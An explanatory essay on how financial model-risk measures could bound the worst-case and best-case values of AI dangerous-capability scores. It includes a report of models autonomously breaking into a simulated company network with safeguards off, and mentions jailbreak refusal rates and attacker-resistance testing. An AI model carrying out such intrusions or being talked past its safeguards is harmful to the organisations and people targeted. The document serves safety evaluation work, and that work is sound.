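# Worst-case and best-case ranges for dangerous-capability scores: how far measures of financial model risk carry over to AI safety tests

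## What does a single dangerous-capability score leave out?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or coaching a novice through making a pathogen. AI companies and government institutes run these tests around a model's release, and companies use the results to help decide which safeguards the model needs. The result is often a single number, such as the share of tasks the model completed.

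On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. The network, Zero Energy, imitates the IT systems of a made-up firm that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike in an earlier test, the institute planted no weak route for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, got in on all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never got in.

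Even a result this lopsided depends on how it is summarized. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, led with the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The institute attached several conditions to the result, which Thesis9 sets out:

- The testers switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
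- Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching or responding. The runs therefore give no information on whether a model could escape detection on a live network.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the testers had planned. The models had no login credentials, but they effectively began as an intruder who already has a foothold.
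- The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud systems and no real users.

These conditions affect the result in different directions. The models would presumably have done worse with safeguards on, defenders at work and no head start. The missing internet connection may have held them back. The small size of the network could have helped or hindered them, since it offers fewer ways in but also less to get lost in. The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". It plans to run the next version of the network from two starting points, one outside and one with a foothold, because the present runs can't measure breaking in separately from moving around once inside. Models that succeed every time from the foothold could still succeed much less often from outside.

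### How a threshold turns a result into a decision

A threshold is the level of measured capability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards. Some thresholds are described in words. One criterion for "Critical", OpenAI's top tier for cybersecurity, is that a model given only a high-level goal can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. The Zero Energy runs are fairly direct evidence on this criterion, and the institute said the runs support OpenAI's own Critical rating.

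The rating affected how OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company told The Guardian that it had put tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and added extra vetting for anyone who wants broader access, as Thesis9 recounts. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, the model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that the company judges to be higher risk. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model past its safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 91.5% figure is also an average over a set of requests that somebody put together.

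Other thresholds are numbers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives a made-up example of good practice. A developer states in advance that a score below 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting will count as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. A novice with an undergraduate science degree scores 60%. If the model scores 60% or above, the question stays open and the developer must test further.

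In the same example, about 30% of the questions concern a narrow set of techniques that most misuse would probably not involve. Suppose a model scores 55% overall, which rules the capability out. If it answered only 20% of the narrow questions correctly, it must have answered 70% of the others correctly, since 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 70 = 55. The model would then be well over the threshold on the questions that bear on the threat.

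### The score as an average somebody chose

In symbols, let *s<sub>i</sub>* be the model's success rate on task *i*, and let *w<sub>i</sub>* be the weight of that task, with all the weights adding up to one. The score is then

*S* = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* *s<sub>i</sub>*.

A benchmark's tasks and their weights form its evaluation distribution. Most benchmarks give every task the same weight, so each kind of task counts in proportion to how many examples of it the benchmark contains. That number may reflect little more than which tasks were easy to write and grade.

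Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, trace this habit to classical test theory, a framework from human testing that treats an observed score as a true score plus a random error that averages to zero. Applied to AI, it defines a model's capability as its average performance over the question distribution and treats every question as equally informative. But a benchmark's designers choose its questions, and the larger population those questions are meant to represent is only implicit. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state what they mean by capability before they draw conclusions from the average, and offer a form for this, the Evaluation Card.

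One model can have very different average scores on different sets of hacking tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 (38%) of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, which use real systems and are grouped by predicted difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34 (15%). On ExploitBench, another hacking benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but it scored 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Both ExploitBench figures come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, so they deserve some caution. Part of the spread could also come from elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and computing budget used in each run. Still, a regulator with a 50% threshold would reach opposite decisions depending on which version of ExploitBench it used.

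### What developers report now

Developers usually publish these results in a model report, or system card, that accompanies a release. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM reporting standard because such reports often omit basic facts about how a test was run. It has 28 criteria, refined with comments from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. A grader gives a report one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

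Several of the criteria concern the evaluation distribution. A developer must state how many items the test had and, if the model saw only part of a longer test, how the developer chose that part. McCaslin and colleagues include this because selection changes what the result means. A subset of unusually hard items may set too high a standard, while a narrower subset can sometimes match the threat better than the full test. For full marks, the developer must also publish a sample question and say whether it is typical in difficulty and relevance. Other criteria cover the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty.

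STREAM covers only how evaluations are reported. A report can comply in full even if its evaluations are, in the words of McCaslin and colleagues, "highly flawed", as long as it gives an outsider enough information to notice. The checklist also has no item for reporting the score under a different mix of tasks. The closest item covers ablations (runs with some component removed) and alternative testing conditions, and a developer could presumably meet it by changing the prompt while keeping the same tasks.

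Actual practice seems to fall well short of this. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, audited more than 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. Their audit spans AI benchmarks of every kind, so it is only an indirect guide to dangerous-capability reports, but the gaps are large:

- In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacks at least one basic setting that a reader would need to rerun the test.
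- For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party has reported a result.
- Where several organisations did report on the same metric, their figures differed by more than the 5% tolerance in about half the cases.

For the problem of task choice, the most useful part of Reuel and colleagues' proposal is a record-keeping requirement that ties every score to a path from a family of benchmarks down to the particular subcategory and scoring rule. A reader who has the results for each subcategory, rather than only the total, can recompute the average under any weights.

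Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, replace the single score with a fixed profile of three measures: the hazardous knowledge a model discloses, how well it resists a persistent attacker, and how usable its output is once the attack succeeds. Among the twelve commercial models they tested on chemical and biological risks, some with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, which a single overall score would have hidden. A profile helps keep such differences visible but does less about task choice, because each measure still depends on which questions or scenarios somebody selected.

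### An invented benchmark

The example below illustrates the effect with an invented model and benchmark. The benchmark has 100 dangerous tasks in four groups, and each task has the same weight.

| Group | Tasks | Success rate | Tasks completed | Points added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5% | 2 | 2 |
| B | 30 | 20% | 6 | 6 |
| C | 20 | 30% | 6 | 6 |
| D | 10 | 60% | 6 | 6 |
| All | 100 | | 20 | 20 |

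The hazard score is the share of dangerous tasks that the model completes. The model completes 20 of the 100 tasks, so its score is 20%. This is below the developer's threshold of 30%, so the model needs no further safeguards.

The model does best on group D, which has the fewest tasks. Group D's ten tasks add as many points to the score as group B's thirty. If the benchmark had 25 tasks in each group and the success rates within the groups stayed the same, the hazard score would be 28.75%. If the group sizes were reversed, so that A had 10 tasks and D had 40, the score would be 37.5% and the model would cross the threshold. The model's abilities are the same in all three cases. Whether the second or third mix is as reasonable as the first depends on what the tasks stand for, which the table doesn't show.

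### Sampling error is a different doubt

Developers who do report uncertainty usually report sampling error, the chance variation from testing a model on a limited number of tasks. If the benchmark's builders had drawn another 100 tasks from the same pool, in the same mix, the model might have completed 17 or 24 of them.

The size of this error is easy to estimate if one treats the tasks as independent draws. For an observed rate *p* on *n* tasks the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.2 × 0.8/100), or 4 percentage points. The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way and runs from about 12% to 28%. A better version for proportions, due to the statistician Edwin B. Wilson, collects every true rate from which a result of 20% would lie within 1.96 standard errors. It runs from about 13% to 29%. (Independence is generous. If many tasks in a group involve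 the same piece of software, a model that fails one will tend to fail the rest, and the honest interval is wider.)

The upper end of the interval, 29%, is just under the 30% threshold. A careful reader might still worry, and a bigger test would help. If the model again scores 20% on a test of 10,000 tasks, the interval shrinks to about 19% to 21%, and sampling error is no longer a reason to worry.

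But the 10,000 tasks are 4,000 of group A, 3,000 of B, 2,000 of C and 1,000 of D. They give a very precise average for that mix, but no evidence about whether the mix is right. The other two mixes still give scores of 28.75% and 37.5%, and both now lie far outside the interval. If anything, the larger test is more likely to mislead an incautious reader, who may take the one-point margin for the whole uncertainty. Jo and Wilson make the related complaint that most evaluations don't try to quantify the full range of uncertainty in these models, of which sampling error is only one part.

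Zero Energy is an extreme case of the same thing. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which by Wilson's formula gives an interval of about 76% to 100% for its success rate on that network under those conditions. Another hundred runs would narrow the interval, but the sample would still contain only one network. Any claim about company networks in general has to rest on an argument about how much other networks resemble this one.

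Adding tasks to a test can't remove uncertainty about which tasks it should include. An evaluator can, however, calculate how much the score varies across the task mixes a reasonable person might have chosen, much as financial analysts report the range of estimates from different risk models when nobody can be sure which model is right.

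## How does finance measure the risk of using the wrong model?

The best-known risk figure in banking is value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small, stated probability over a stated period. If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of $10 million at the 1% level (which some authors call the 99% VaR), the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. Expected shortfall measures how bad those worst days are, which VaR does not. At the 1% level, it is the average loss over the worst 1% of outcomes.

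A bank has to estimate both figures from past prices. Extreme losses are rare, so the estimates depend heavily on the shape the bank assumes for the distribution of gains and losses. Suppose a portfolio's daily result averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1 million. If the results follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the 1% VaR is $2.33 million. Under another distribution with the same average and standard deviation, it can be several times as large.

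Model risk is the danger of relying on a model that is wrong. It has cost banks money, mostly through models that price complicated contracts. *Model uncertainty and its impact on the pricing of derivative instruments* (Cont, 2006) describes two cases from 1997. Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi lost $83 million because its own model overvalued a portfolio of swaps and options on US interest rates. A few weeks later, NatWest Capital Markets announced a £50 million loss on mispriced interest-rate options.

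### Recomputing the figure under other models

Kerkhof, Melenberg and Schumacher (2010), in *Model risk and capital reserves*, proposed a way for banks to set money aside for the risk of using the wrong model. They set out the method in detail in an earlier working paper, *Model Risk and Regulatory Capital* (2002). The bank collects a tolerance set of plausible alternatives around the model it uses. It computes the risk figure under every model in the set and takes the highest. Model risk is this worst case minus the figure from the bank's own model, an amount of money the bank can hold as a reserve.

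Kerkhof and colleagues separate two sources of model risk. Estimation risk arises when the bank has the right family of distributions but the wrong parameters, such as a standard deviation that is slightly too low. Misspecification risk arises when the family itself is wrong. Estimation risk resembles the sampling error in a benchmark score, and more data reduces it. But if returns aren't normal, more data won't make a normal distribution the right choice.

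In the working paper, Kerkhof and colleagues compared the effects of misestimating a model's parameters and assuming the wrong distribution, using twenty years of daily returns from the S&P 500, the index of large US companies, ending in October 2001. If the normal model were right, losses would exceed its 1% VaR on 1% of days, but they exceeded it on 2.1%. Allowing for estimation error, by taking the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval within the normal family, lowered the rate only to 1.7%. Dropping the assumption of normality and taking the pessimistic end of an interval around the observed distribution of returns lowered it to 1.0%. For the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar, the three rates were 1.9%, 1.4% and 0.6%, so the last correction was more cautious than it needed to be. In both markets, assuming a normal distribution contributed more to the underestimate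 of risk than errors in estimating its parameters did.

### The absolute and relative measures

A reserve in dollars is awkward for comparisons, since a gap of $4 million is large for a small portfolio and trivial for a huge one. Barrieu and Scandolo (2013), in *Assessing Financial Model Risk*, replace it with pure numbers, and they bring in the best case as well as the worst. Let *R*<sub>0</sub> be the risk figure under the reference model, the one the bank actually uses. Let *R*<sub>max</sub> and *R*<sub>min</sub> be the highest and lowest figures over the tolerance set, which includes the reference model. The absolute measure is

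AM = *R*<sub>max</sub> / *R*<sub>0</sub> − 1,

and the relative measure is

RM = (*R*<sub>max</sub> − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (*R*<sub>max</sub> − *R*<sub>min</sub>).

Both formulas need some conditions to make sense. The reported figure must be positive, the two extremes must be finite, and they must differ.

AM is the proportion by which the worst case exceeds the reported figure. An AM of 0.4 means the risk could be 40% higher than reported. RM is the position of the reported figure within the bracket, the interval from the best case to the worst. It is 0 if the reported figure is the worst case and 1 if it is the best case, so a high RM counts against the reference model.

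The two measures react differently when the tolerance set grows. In this invented example, a bank reports a VaR of $10 million and widens its tolerance set twice:

| Tolerance set | Best case ($m) | Reported ($m) | Worst case ($m) | AM | RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 10 | 14 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Milder models added | 4 | 10 | 14 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Harsher models added too | 4 | 10 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

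AM never falls as the set grows, because adding models can't lower the worst case, but RM can rise or fall. In the second row, the bank only adds models that make its portfolio look safe. The worst case stays the same, but RM drops from 0.67 to 0.40, so someone who looked only at RM would wrongly conclude that the bank had become more cautious.

AM has its own weakness because it depends on where zero lies. If the bank in the first row adds $5 million in cash to the portfolio, every VaR figure falls by $5 million, to 3, 5 and 9. AM doubles to 0.80 although the uncertainty about the risky holdings is unchanged, while RM stays at 0.67. Changing the currency or doubling every position leaves both measures unchanged.

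Barrieu and Scandolo therefore use AM to measure the size of the model risk and RM for ranking, especially for comparing several candidate reference models against one set of alternatives. As long as that set stays the same, RM falls linearly as the reported figure rises, so the most cautious reference model has the lowest RM.

### What the mean and the variance leave open

For their main example, Barrieu and Scandolo suppose that the bank knows the mean and the variance of its results and nothing else. The tolerance set then contains every distribution, of any shape, with that mean and variance. With a mean of zero and losses in units of the standard deviation, the highest and lowest VaR at level α have exact formulas:

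*R*<sub>max</sub> = √((1 − α)/α), *R*<sub>min</sub> = −√(α/(1 − α)).

At the 1% level, the worst-case VaR is √99, or 9.95 standard deviations, and the best case is −0.10, a small gain. The normal model gives 2.33. AM is 9.95/2.33 − 1, or about 3.28, and RM is (9.95 − 2.33)/(9.95 + 0.10), or about 0.76. The true VaR could be more than four times the reported one, and the normal model's figure is about three quarters of the way from the worst case to the best.

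A simple portfolio that reaches the worst case gains 0.10 standard deviations on 99 days in 100 and loses 9.95 on the remaining day. Its results average zero and have a standard deviation of one, as required, and its 1% VaR is 9.95. A firm that sells insurance against rare disasters has roughly this profile. If the disaster becomes very slightly rarer than one day in 100, the portfolio is almost the same, but the disaster no longer fills the worst 1% of days, so the 1% VaR drops to −0.10, which is the best case.

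Expected shortfall would hardly change between these two portfolios, because it averages over the whole tail. Its worst case over the same tolerance set is also 9.95, its best case is 0, and the normal model gives 2.67. This makes AM about 2.73 and RM about 0.73, both a little lower than for VaR. Barrieu and Scandolo point out that this goes against a common belief that expected shortfall is more sensitive than VaR to the choice of model.

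A reference model with fatter tails, meaning more frequent extreme results, can give a more or less cautious estimate than the normal model, depending on the probability level. At the 1% level, a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard fat-tailed choice, raises VaR to 2.62 and lowers AM to about 2.80. At the 5% level, its VaR is 1.36, against 1.64 for the normal model, and its AM is higher. Barrieu and Scandolo find that the order of the two VaRs reverses at around the 1.5% level.

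### Where the Basel multiplier of 3 to 4 comes from

Bank regulators were already multiplying VaR by a safety factor before anyone had proposed these measures. Barrieu and Scandolo describe the rules of the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks. Under those rules, the main part of a bank's capital charge for market losses was the larger of today's ten-day VaR at the 1% level and the average of the past 60 days' figures times a multiplier. The multiplier was at least 3, and the regulator could raise it to 4 if the bank's past VaR figures had performed poorly. In normal conditions, the multiplied average was larger.

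Stahl offered a justification for this range in 1997, which Barrieu and Scandolo retrace. The argument uses Chebyshev's inequality: for any distribution with a finite variance, the probability of a result at least *q* standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/*q*². Setting 1/*q*² equal to α gives *q* = 1/√α, so no such distribution can produce a loss beyond *q* standard deviations from the mean with probability above α. At the 1% level, *q* is 10. The normal model gives 2.33 standard deviations, so the multiplier is 10/2.33, or about 4.3. The same calculation gives 3.2 at the 2.5% level and 2.7 at 5%.

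At the usual levels, the multipliers are therefore "broadly" between 3 and 4, as Barrieu and Scandolo put it, although the 1% level used in the rule gives a multiplier slightly above 4. Chebyshev's inequality is also looser than necessary, because it counts large gains along with large losses. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version, replaces 1/*q*² with 1/(1 + *q*²) and gives the 9.95 of the previous example. The multiplier becomes 4.28, which is AM plus one.

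The looseness of Chebyshev's inequality matters little for VaR but a lot for expected shortfall. Extending Stahl's argument to expected shortfall gives a worst case of 20 standard deviations at the 1% level and suggests multipliers between 4 and 8. The true worst case is 9.95 standard deviations, about half as large, and the multiplier again falls roughly between 3 and 4. Barrieu and Scandolo insist on the exact extremes of the tolerance set to avoid this kind of overstatement.

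Kerkhof and colleagues calculated the same kind of multiplier from their market data by dividing the worst-case VaR by the normal model's VaR. A multiplier of 2 was more than enough for the S&P 500 over the whole period, and 1.6 was enough for the pound and the dollar. These multipliers correspond to AM values of at most about 1.0 and 0.6, compared with 3.28 in Barrieu and Scandolo's example. Both calculations use a normal reference model and a 1% level. The difference comes from the tolerance set, because Kerkhof and colleagues include only distributions close to the observed returns, while Barrieu and Scandolo include every distribution with the right mean and variance. In the 2010 article, Kerkhof and colleagues conclude that estimation and misspecification risk together explain about half of the regulators' multiplier.

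### Very small tolerance sets

A bank that is nearly sure of its model may want to know only how small errors would affect it. For this case, Barrieu and Scandolo define the local measure, LM, as the limit of RM as the tolerance set shrinks to the reference model alone. The numerator and denominator of RM both go to zero, but their ratio can still converge to a value between 0 and 1.

One natural way to shrink the set is to keep only distributions close to the reference. The Kolmogorov distance between two distributions is the largest gap between their cumulative distribution functions, which give the probability of a result at or below each value. A tolerance set of radius ε around the reference contains every distribution whose cumulative function differs from the reference's by at most ε at every point. The worst-case VaR at level α is the reference model's VaR at level α − ε, and the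 best case is its VaR at level α + ε. For very small ε, the worst and best cases are almost equally far from the reported figure, so it lies about halfway between them and LM is one half.

Barrieu and Scandolo prove that LM is one half for VaR at any level and for every reference distribution that has a density. They prove the same result for the Lévy distance, which also allows small sideways shifts. Because LM is the same for all these reference models, it can't help anyone decide between a cautious model and a reckless one.

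The result holds only as the radius shrinks to zero. With a normal reference and a 1% level, RM is about 0.52 at a radius of 0.1 percentage points and 0.61 at 0.5 percentage points. It rises because quantiles are further apart deeper in the tail, so the worst case moves away from the reference faster than the best case does.

It also depends on how the set shrinks. Barrieu and Scandolo's second construction mixes the reference distribution with a small share, at most ε, of any other distribution that has the same mean and variance. The local measure is then

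LM = 1 − α(1 + VaR²),

with VaR in standard deviations. For the normal model at the 1% level, this is about 0.94. The reason is a lack of symmetry. The normal model puts 1% of its probability on losses beyond 2.33 standard deviations. The distribution in the mix can have up to 15.6% there, but it can't have less than zero, so a small admixture can do far more harm than good. Two reasonable ideas of a "small change" put the same model halfway between the extremes and almost at the best case.

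### Cont's test for membership of the set

Much depends on which models the tolerance set excludes. Cont has an unusually firm rule for derivatives, which are contracts whose payoff depends on the price of something else, such as a share. Many simple options trade all day and have a market price. A more unusual contract has no market price, so a bank that sells one fits a model to the prices of the traded options and uses that model to price the contract.

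Cont requires every model in the set to reproduce the market prices of chosen benchmark instruments, at least to within the gap between the buying and selling prices. Cont then measures model uncertainty for any other contract as the highest price under these models minus the lowest. The benchmarks restrict the set using prices that the bank doesn't control. Cont warns that without them, such measures "may range between zero and infinity". Adding more traded options to the list of benchmarks excludes more models, which tends to narrow the range for other contracts.

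Even a strict test of this kind can leave a wide range. Cont compares two models of a share price. In one, the price makes sudden jumps, and in the other it moves continuously, with a volatility that varies with time and with the price itself. Cont fits the second model to the first so that they agree on the price of every benchmark option, here every ordinary call with a maturity between 0.1 years and one year and a strike price within 10% of the current share price. One of these calls is worth 3.54 under both models. But a knock-out call, a fairly common contract that becomes worthless if the share price ever touches a set barrier, is worth 2.73 under the continuous model and 1.63 under the jump model. The difference of 1.10 is 40% of the higher price.

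Fitting every model exactly can be difficult, so Cont also offers a softer version that admits models that misprice the benchmarks but penalizes their errors. To find the upper limit for a contract, one subtracts each model's total pricing error on the benchmarks from its price for the contract, then takes the highest result. If a model misprices the benchmarks by 0.50 in total, its price is reduced by 0.50. At least one model in the set must still match the benchmarks exactly.

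Regulators have also asked for such ranges. The journal version of Barrieu and Scandolo's paper, *Assessing financial model risk* (2014), cites a draft European Union standard that would require banks to calculate a range of plausible valuations from alternative models when an asset's market value is unclear. Barrieu and Scandolo suggest using these valuations instead of risk figures in AM and RM.

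### Worst case or average?

One could also average over the models in the set. Bayesian model averaging gives each model a starting probability, updates it according to how well the model explains the data, and averages the models' answers, weighted by the updated probabilities. Cont prefers the worst case, as do Kerkhof and colleagues, for similar reasons.

Averaging across models requires a starting probability for each one, and Cont doubts that anyone can sensibly say how much more likely a jump model is than a continuous one. Kerkhof and colleagues call the choice "difficult and arbitrary". Averaging can also require a lot of computation. Cont's main objection is that averaging improves predictions, whereas a risk manager wants to know how far the prediction could be off. He says that in practice, risk managers average over scenarios within a model but use worst cases, such as stress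 tests, when they doubt the model itself.

The knock-out call supports this view. With equal weights, the average price is 2.18, and a bank that used it would be wrong by 0.55 whichever of the two models was right. The bank can't use the benchmark prices to choose better weights, because both models fit those prices equally well.

Averaging still has much in its favor. Cont grants that it gives more stable estimates, and it fits the classical theory of decisions under uncertainty, which treats doubt about the model like any other doubt. One badly chosen model can determine a worst-case result, but it would have only a small weight in an average. Cont notes that worst-case reasoning amounts to an infinite aversion to model uncertainty, and few people would choose that attitude in general. Worst-case reasoning also doesn't really avoid the problem of weights, because deciding which models belong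 in the set is a crude way of weighting them, with each model either fully in or fully out.

The worst case seems better than the average for checking whether a limit could be exceeded, provided that something like Cont's benchmarks keeps absurd models out. The average is better for a best guess. A bank can report both, and the literature on averaging has its own measure of how widely the models' answers are spread.

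### How much do working models disagree?

Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014), in *Model Risk of Risk Models*, measured how much the models that banks use disagree. They compared six common methods of forecasting VaR, from a simple replay of past returns to models with changing volatility and fat tails. With each method, they forecast the one-day VaR at the 1% level for the shares of 439 large US financial institutions between 1970 and 2012, using the previous 1,000 days of data. For each share and each day, they divided the highest forecast by the lowest to get a risk ratio, which would be close to 1 if the methods agreed.

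The average ratio was 2.26. The median company's highest daily ratio was 7.62, and 95% of companies stayed below 23.14, but the most extreme ratio was 71.43. That last figure is somewhat suspect, because Danielsson and colleagues report that one of the fat-tailed methods sometimes fitted the data badly and produced unusually high forecasts. But a July 2014 revision of the paper adds that the large ratios don't come from any single method, and that none of the six is always the highest or the lowest.

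Disagreement was much greater in crises, as the highest ratios in several periods show:

| Period | S&P 500 | JP Morgan |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 recession | 2.05 | 2.49 |
| 1987 stock market crash | 9.52 | 10.38 |
| 1990–91 recession | 2.06 | 3.82 |
| 1998 Russian debt and hedge fund crisis | 4.73 | 3.33 |
| 2001 recession | 2.02 | 2.31 |
| 2007–09 recession and financial crisis | 6.74 | 6.90 |
| Average over all days, 1974–2012 | 1.76 | 1.88 |

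The ratios rise during market panics but barely during ordinary recessions. Danielsson and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random portfolios of the hundred largest institutions. The ratios were higher in each crisis than in the year before it, except in the 1990 recession, and the difference was statistically significant for 1987, 1998 and 2008. In the 2014 versions of the paper, they described market uncertainty as a cause of model risk. In the abstract of the 2016 journal article, *Model risk of risk models*, they kept the finding that the two rise together but dropped the claim about cause.

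Danielsson and colleagues suspect two reasons for the pattern. Crises are so rare that the data behind a forecast may not contain one. The models also treat shocks as coming from outside the market, when traders' own reactions help to create them. These problems are hard to see in calm periods, because methods that disagreed sharply in normal times would probably have fallen out of use.

The risk ratio is simpler than AM and RM because it doesn't depend on which model the bank uses. If the ratio is 2.26, for example, a bank that uses the highest of the six forecasts has an AM and RM of 0, while a bank that uses the lowest has an AM of 1.26 and an RM of 1. A bank may well prefer the lowest forecast, because a lower VaR means it has to hold less capital.

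Banks also check their models directly by backtesting, which means counting how often actual losses exceeded the forecast, as Kerkhof and colleagues did with the S&P 500. *Risk models-at-risk* adjusts a model's risk forecasts according to its past record of these violations. This has the advantage of relying on what happened instead of on a list of alternative models. Danielsson and colleagues doubt that backtesting works where it matters most, because there are too few crises to test against and a model can pass one backtest and fail another.

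## How are the worst and best case of a test score computed?

To apply the method from finance, an evaluator keeps the measured success rate *s<sub>i</sub>* on each task and changes only the weights *v<sub>i</sub>*, which must add up to one. Each choice of weights gives a score, Σ *v<sub>i</sub>* *s<sub>i</sub>*. The worst case is the highest score over the tolerance set, and the best case is the lowest.

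Reweighting needs no new test runs. Glasserman and Xu (2014), in *Robust risk measurement and model risk*, point to the same advantage in finance, where the bounds on model error take very little computing beyond the original risk estimate. However, reweighting can't account for tasks missing from the benchmark.

The worst and best case depend heavily on what the evaluator may reweight. In the running example, the model completes 20 of 100 tasks and the threshold is 30%. The model stays below the threshold if the evaluator reweights the four groups of tasks, but not if the evaluator reweights individual tasks.

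### Reweighting groups of tasks

Suppose the evaluator accepts any mix in which each group has between half and twice its share of the benchmark. (The factor of two is only an illustration.) With *w<sub>g</sub>* for a group's benchmark share and *s<sub>g</sub>* for its success rate, the worst case is the solution of a small linear programme:

maximize Σ *v<sub>g</sub>* *s<sub>g</sub>*, subject to Σ *v<sub>g</sub>* = 1 and ½ *w<sub>g</sub>* ≤ *v<sub>g</sub>* ≤ 2 *w<sub>g</sub>*.

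This problem can be solved by hand. Every group first gets its minimum weight, which uses up half of the total. In the worst case, the other 50 percentage points go first to the group where the model does best, then to the next best group whenever one reaches its maximum. Group D takes 15 points, group C takes 30, and group B takes the last 5. In the best case, the points go first to group A, where the model does worst, and it has room for all 50.

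| Group | Success rate | Benchmark share | Allowed range | Share in worst case | Share in best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40% | 20–80% | 20% | 70% |
| B | 20% | 30% | 15–60% | 20% | 15% |
| C | 30% | 20% | 10–40% | 40% | 10% |
| D | 60% | 10% | 5–20% | 20% | 5% |
| Hazard score | | 20% | | 29% | 12.5% |

The score ranges from 12.5% in the best case to 29% in the worst. The absolute measure (AM), the proportion by which the worst case exceeds the reported score of 20%, is 29/20 − 1 = 0.45. The relative measure (RM), the distance from the worst case to the reported score as a fraction of the whole range, is (29 − 20)/(29 − 12.5), or about 0.55. Only AM is needed to check the 30% threshold. With a reported score of 20%, the worst case stays below 30% as long as AM is less than 0.5, so the model narrowly passes.

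The two other mixes from earlier, one with equal groups and one with the group sizes reversed, fall outside this tolerance set because both more than double the share of group D. The verdict therefore depends on the choice of two as the limit. If the evaluator allows a factor of about 2.14 in each direction, the worst case reaches 30%. Stating this break-even factor in a report would let readers judge whether a shift of that size is plausible.

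The range between the worst and best case depends on how unevenly the model performs across groups. If its success rate were the same in every group, reweighting the groups would not change the score. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, found this pattern on ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks. When they removed some of the questions on overrepresented topics, average accuracy changed substantially on benchmarks where performance was uneven across topics and stayed fairly stable on the others.

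### Reweighting single tasks

The same limits can also apply to each task separately. Each task has a weight of 1% in the benchmark, so its new weight may lie between 0.5% and 2%. In the worst case, the 20 completed tasks get 2% each and the 80 failed tasks share the remaining 60%, so the score is 40%. In the best case, the completed tasks get 0.5% each and the score is 10%. AM is 1.0 and RM is 0.67.

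For any reported score *S* up to one third, this method gives a worst case of 2*S* and a best case of *S*/2, regardless of the groups, so AM is always 1 and RM is always two thirds. The worst and best cases therefore add no information to the score. With a threshold of 30%, every model that scores 15% or more reaches the threshold in its worst case, whether it succeeds on one narrow kind of task or a little on everything.

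The task bracket must be at least as wide as the group bracket. Doubling the weight of a group is the same as doubling the weight of every task in it, so the task limits allow every reweighting that the group limits allow. Splitting the groups more finely can widen the bracket but never narrow it. With the whole benchmark as one group, the bracket is a single point at 20%. With four groups it is 12.5% to 29%, and with a hundred groups of one task each it is 10% to 40%.

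### Relative entropy and exponential reweighting

Fixed limits of a half and two are crude, because a mix that pushes every group to its limit counts as no less plausible than one that barely moves. In *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, Breuer and Csiszár (2013) limit the total amount of change instead. One of their measures of change, which Glasserman and Xu also use, is relative entropy:

*D* = Σ *v<sub>i</sub>* ln(*v<sub>i</sub>*/*w<sub>i</sub>*).

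*D* is zero when the new weights equal the old ones and grows as they move apart. The tolerance set is a ball containing all mixes with *D* at most a chosen radius *k*.

Breuer and Csiszár show that, for radii that aren't too large, the extreme mixes have an exponential form:

*v<sub>i</sub>* = *w<sub>i</sub>* e<sup>θ*s<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / Σ *w<sub>j</sub>* e<sup>θ*s<sub>j</sub>*</sup>.

A positive θ moves weight towards tasks on which the model succeeds, and a negative θ moves weight away from them. The algorithm is a search for a single number. Choose θ, compute the weights and their relative entropy, and adjust θ until *D* equals *k*. There is usually one positive solution, which gives the worst case, and one negative solution, which gives the best. (Breuer and Csiszár work with profits, so in their paper the signs are the other way round.)

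When single tasks are reweighted and each is either completed or failed, all completed tasks get the same weight, and so do all failed ones. If *q* is the new score, the relative entropy is

*D* = *q* ln(*q*/0.2) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/0.8).

At a radius of 0.105, the best case is about 4% and the worst case is about 40%. In the worst case θ is 0.98, so each completed task weighs e<sup>0.98</sup>, or 2.67, times as much as a failed one. These weights give the same mix as the worst case with task limits of a half and two. The best case is much lower than before because the ball sets no minimum weight for a task, so the weight of a completed task can fall to about a fifth of its original value.

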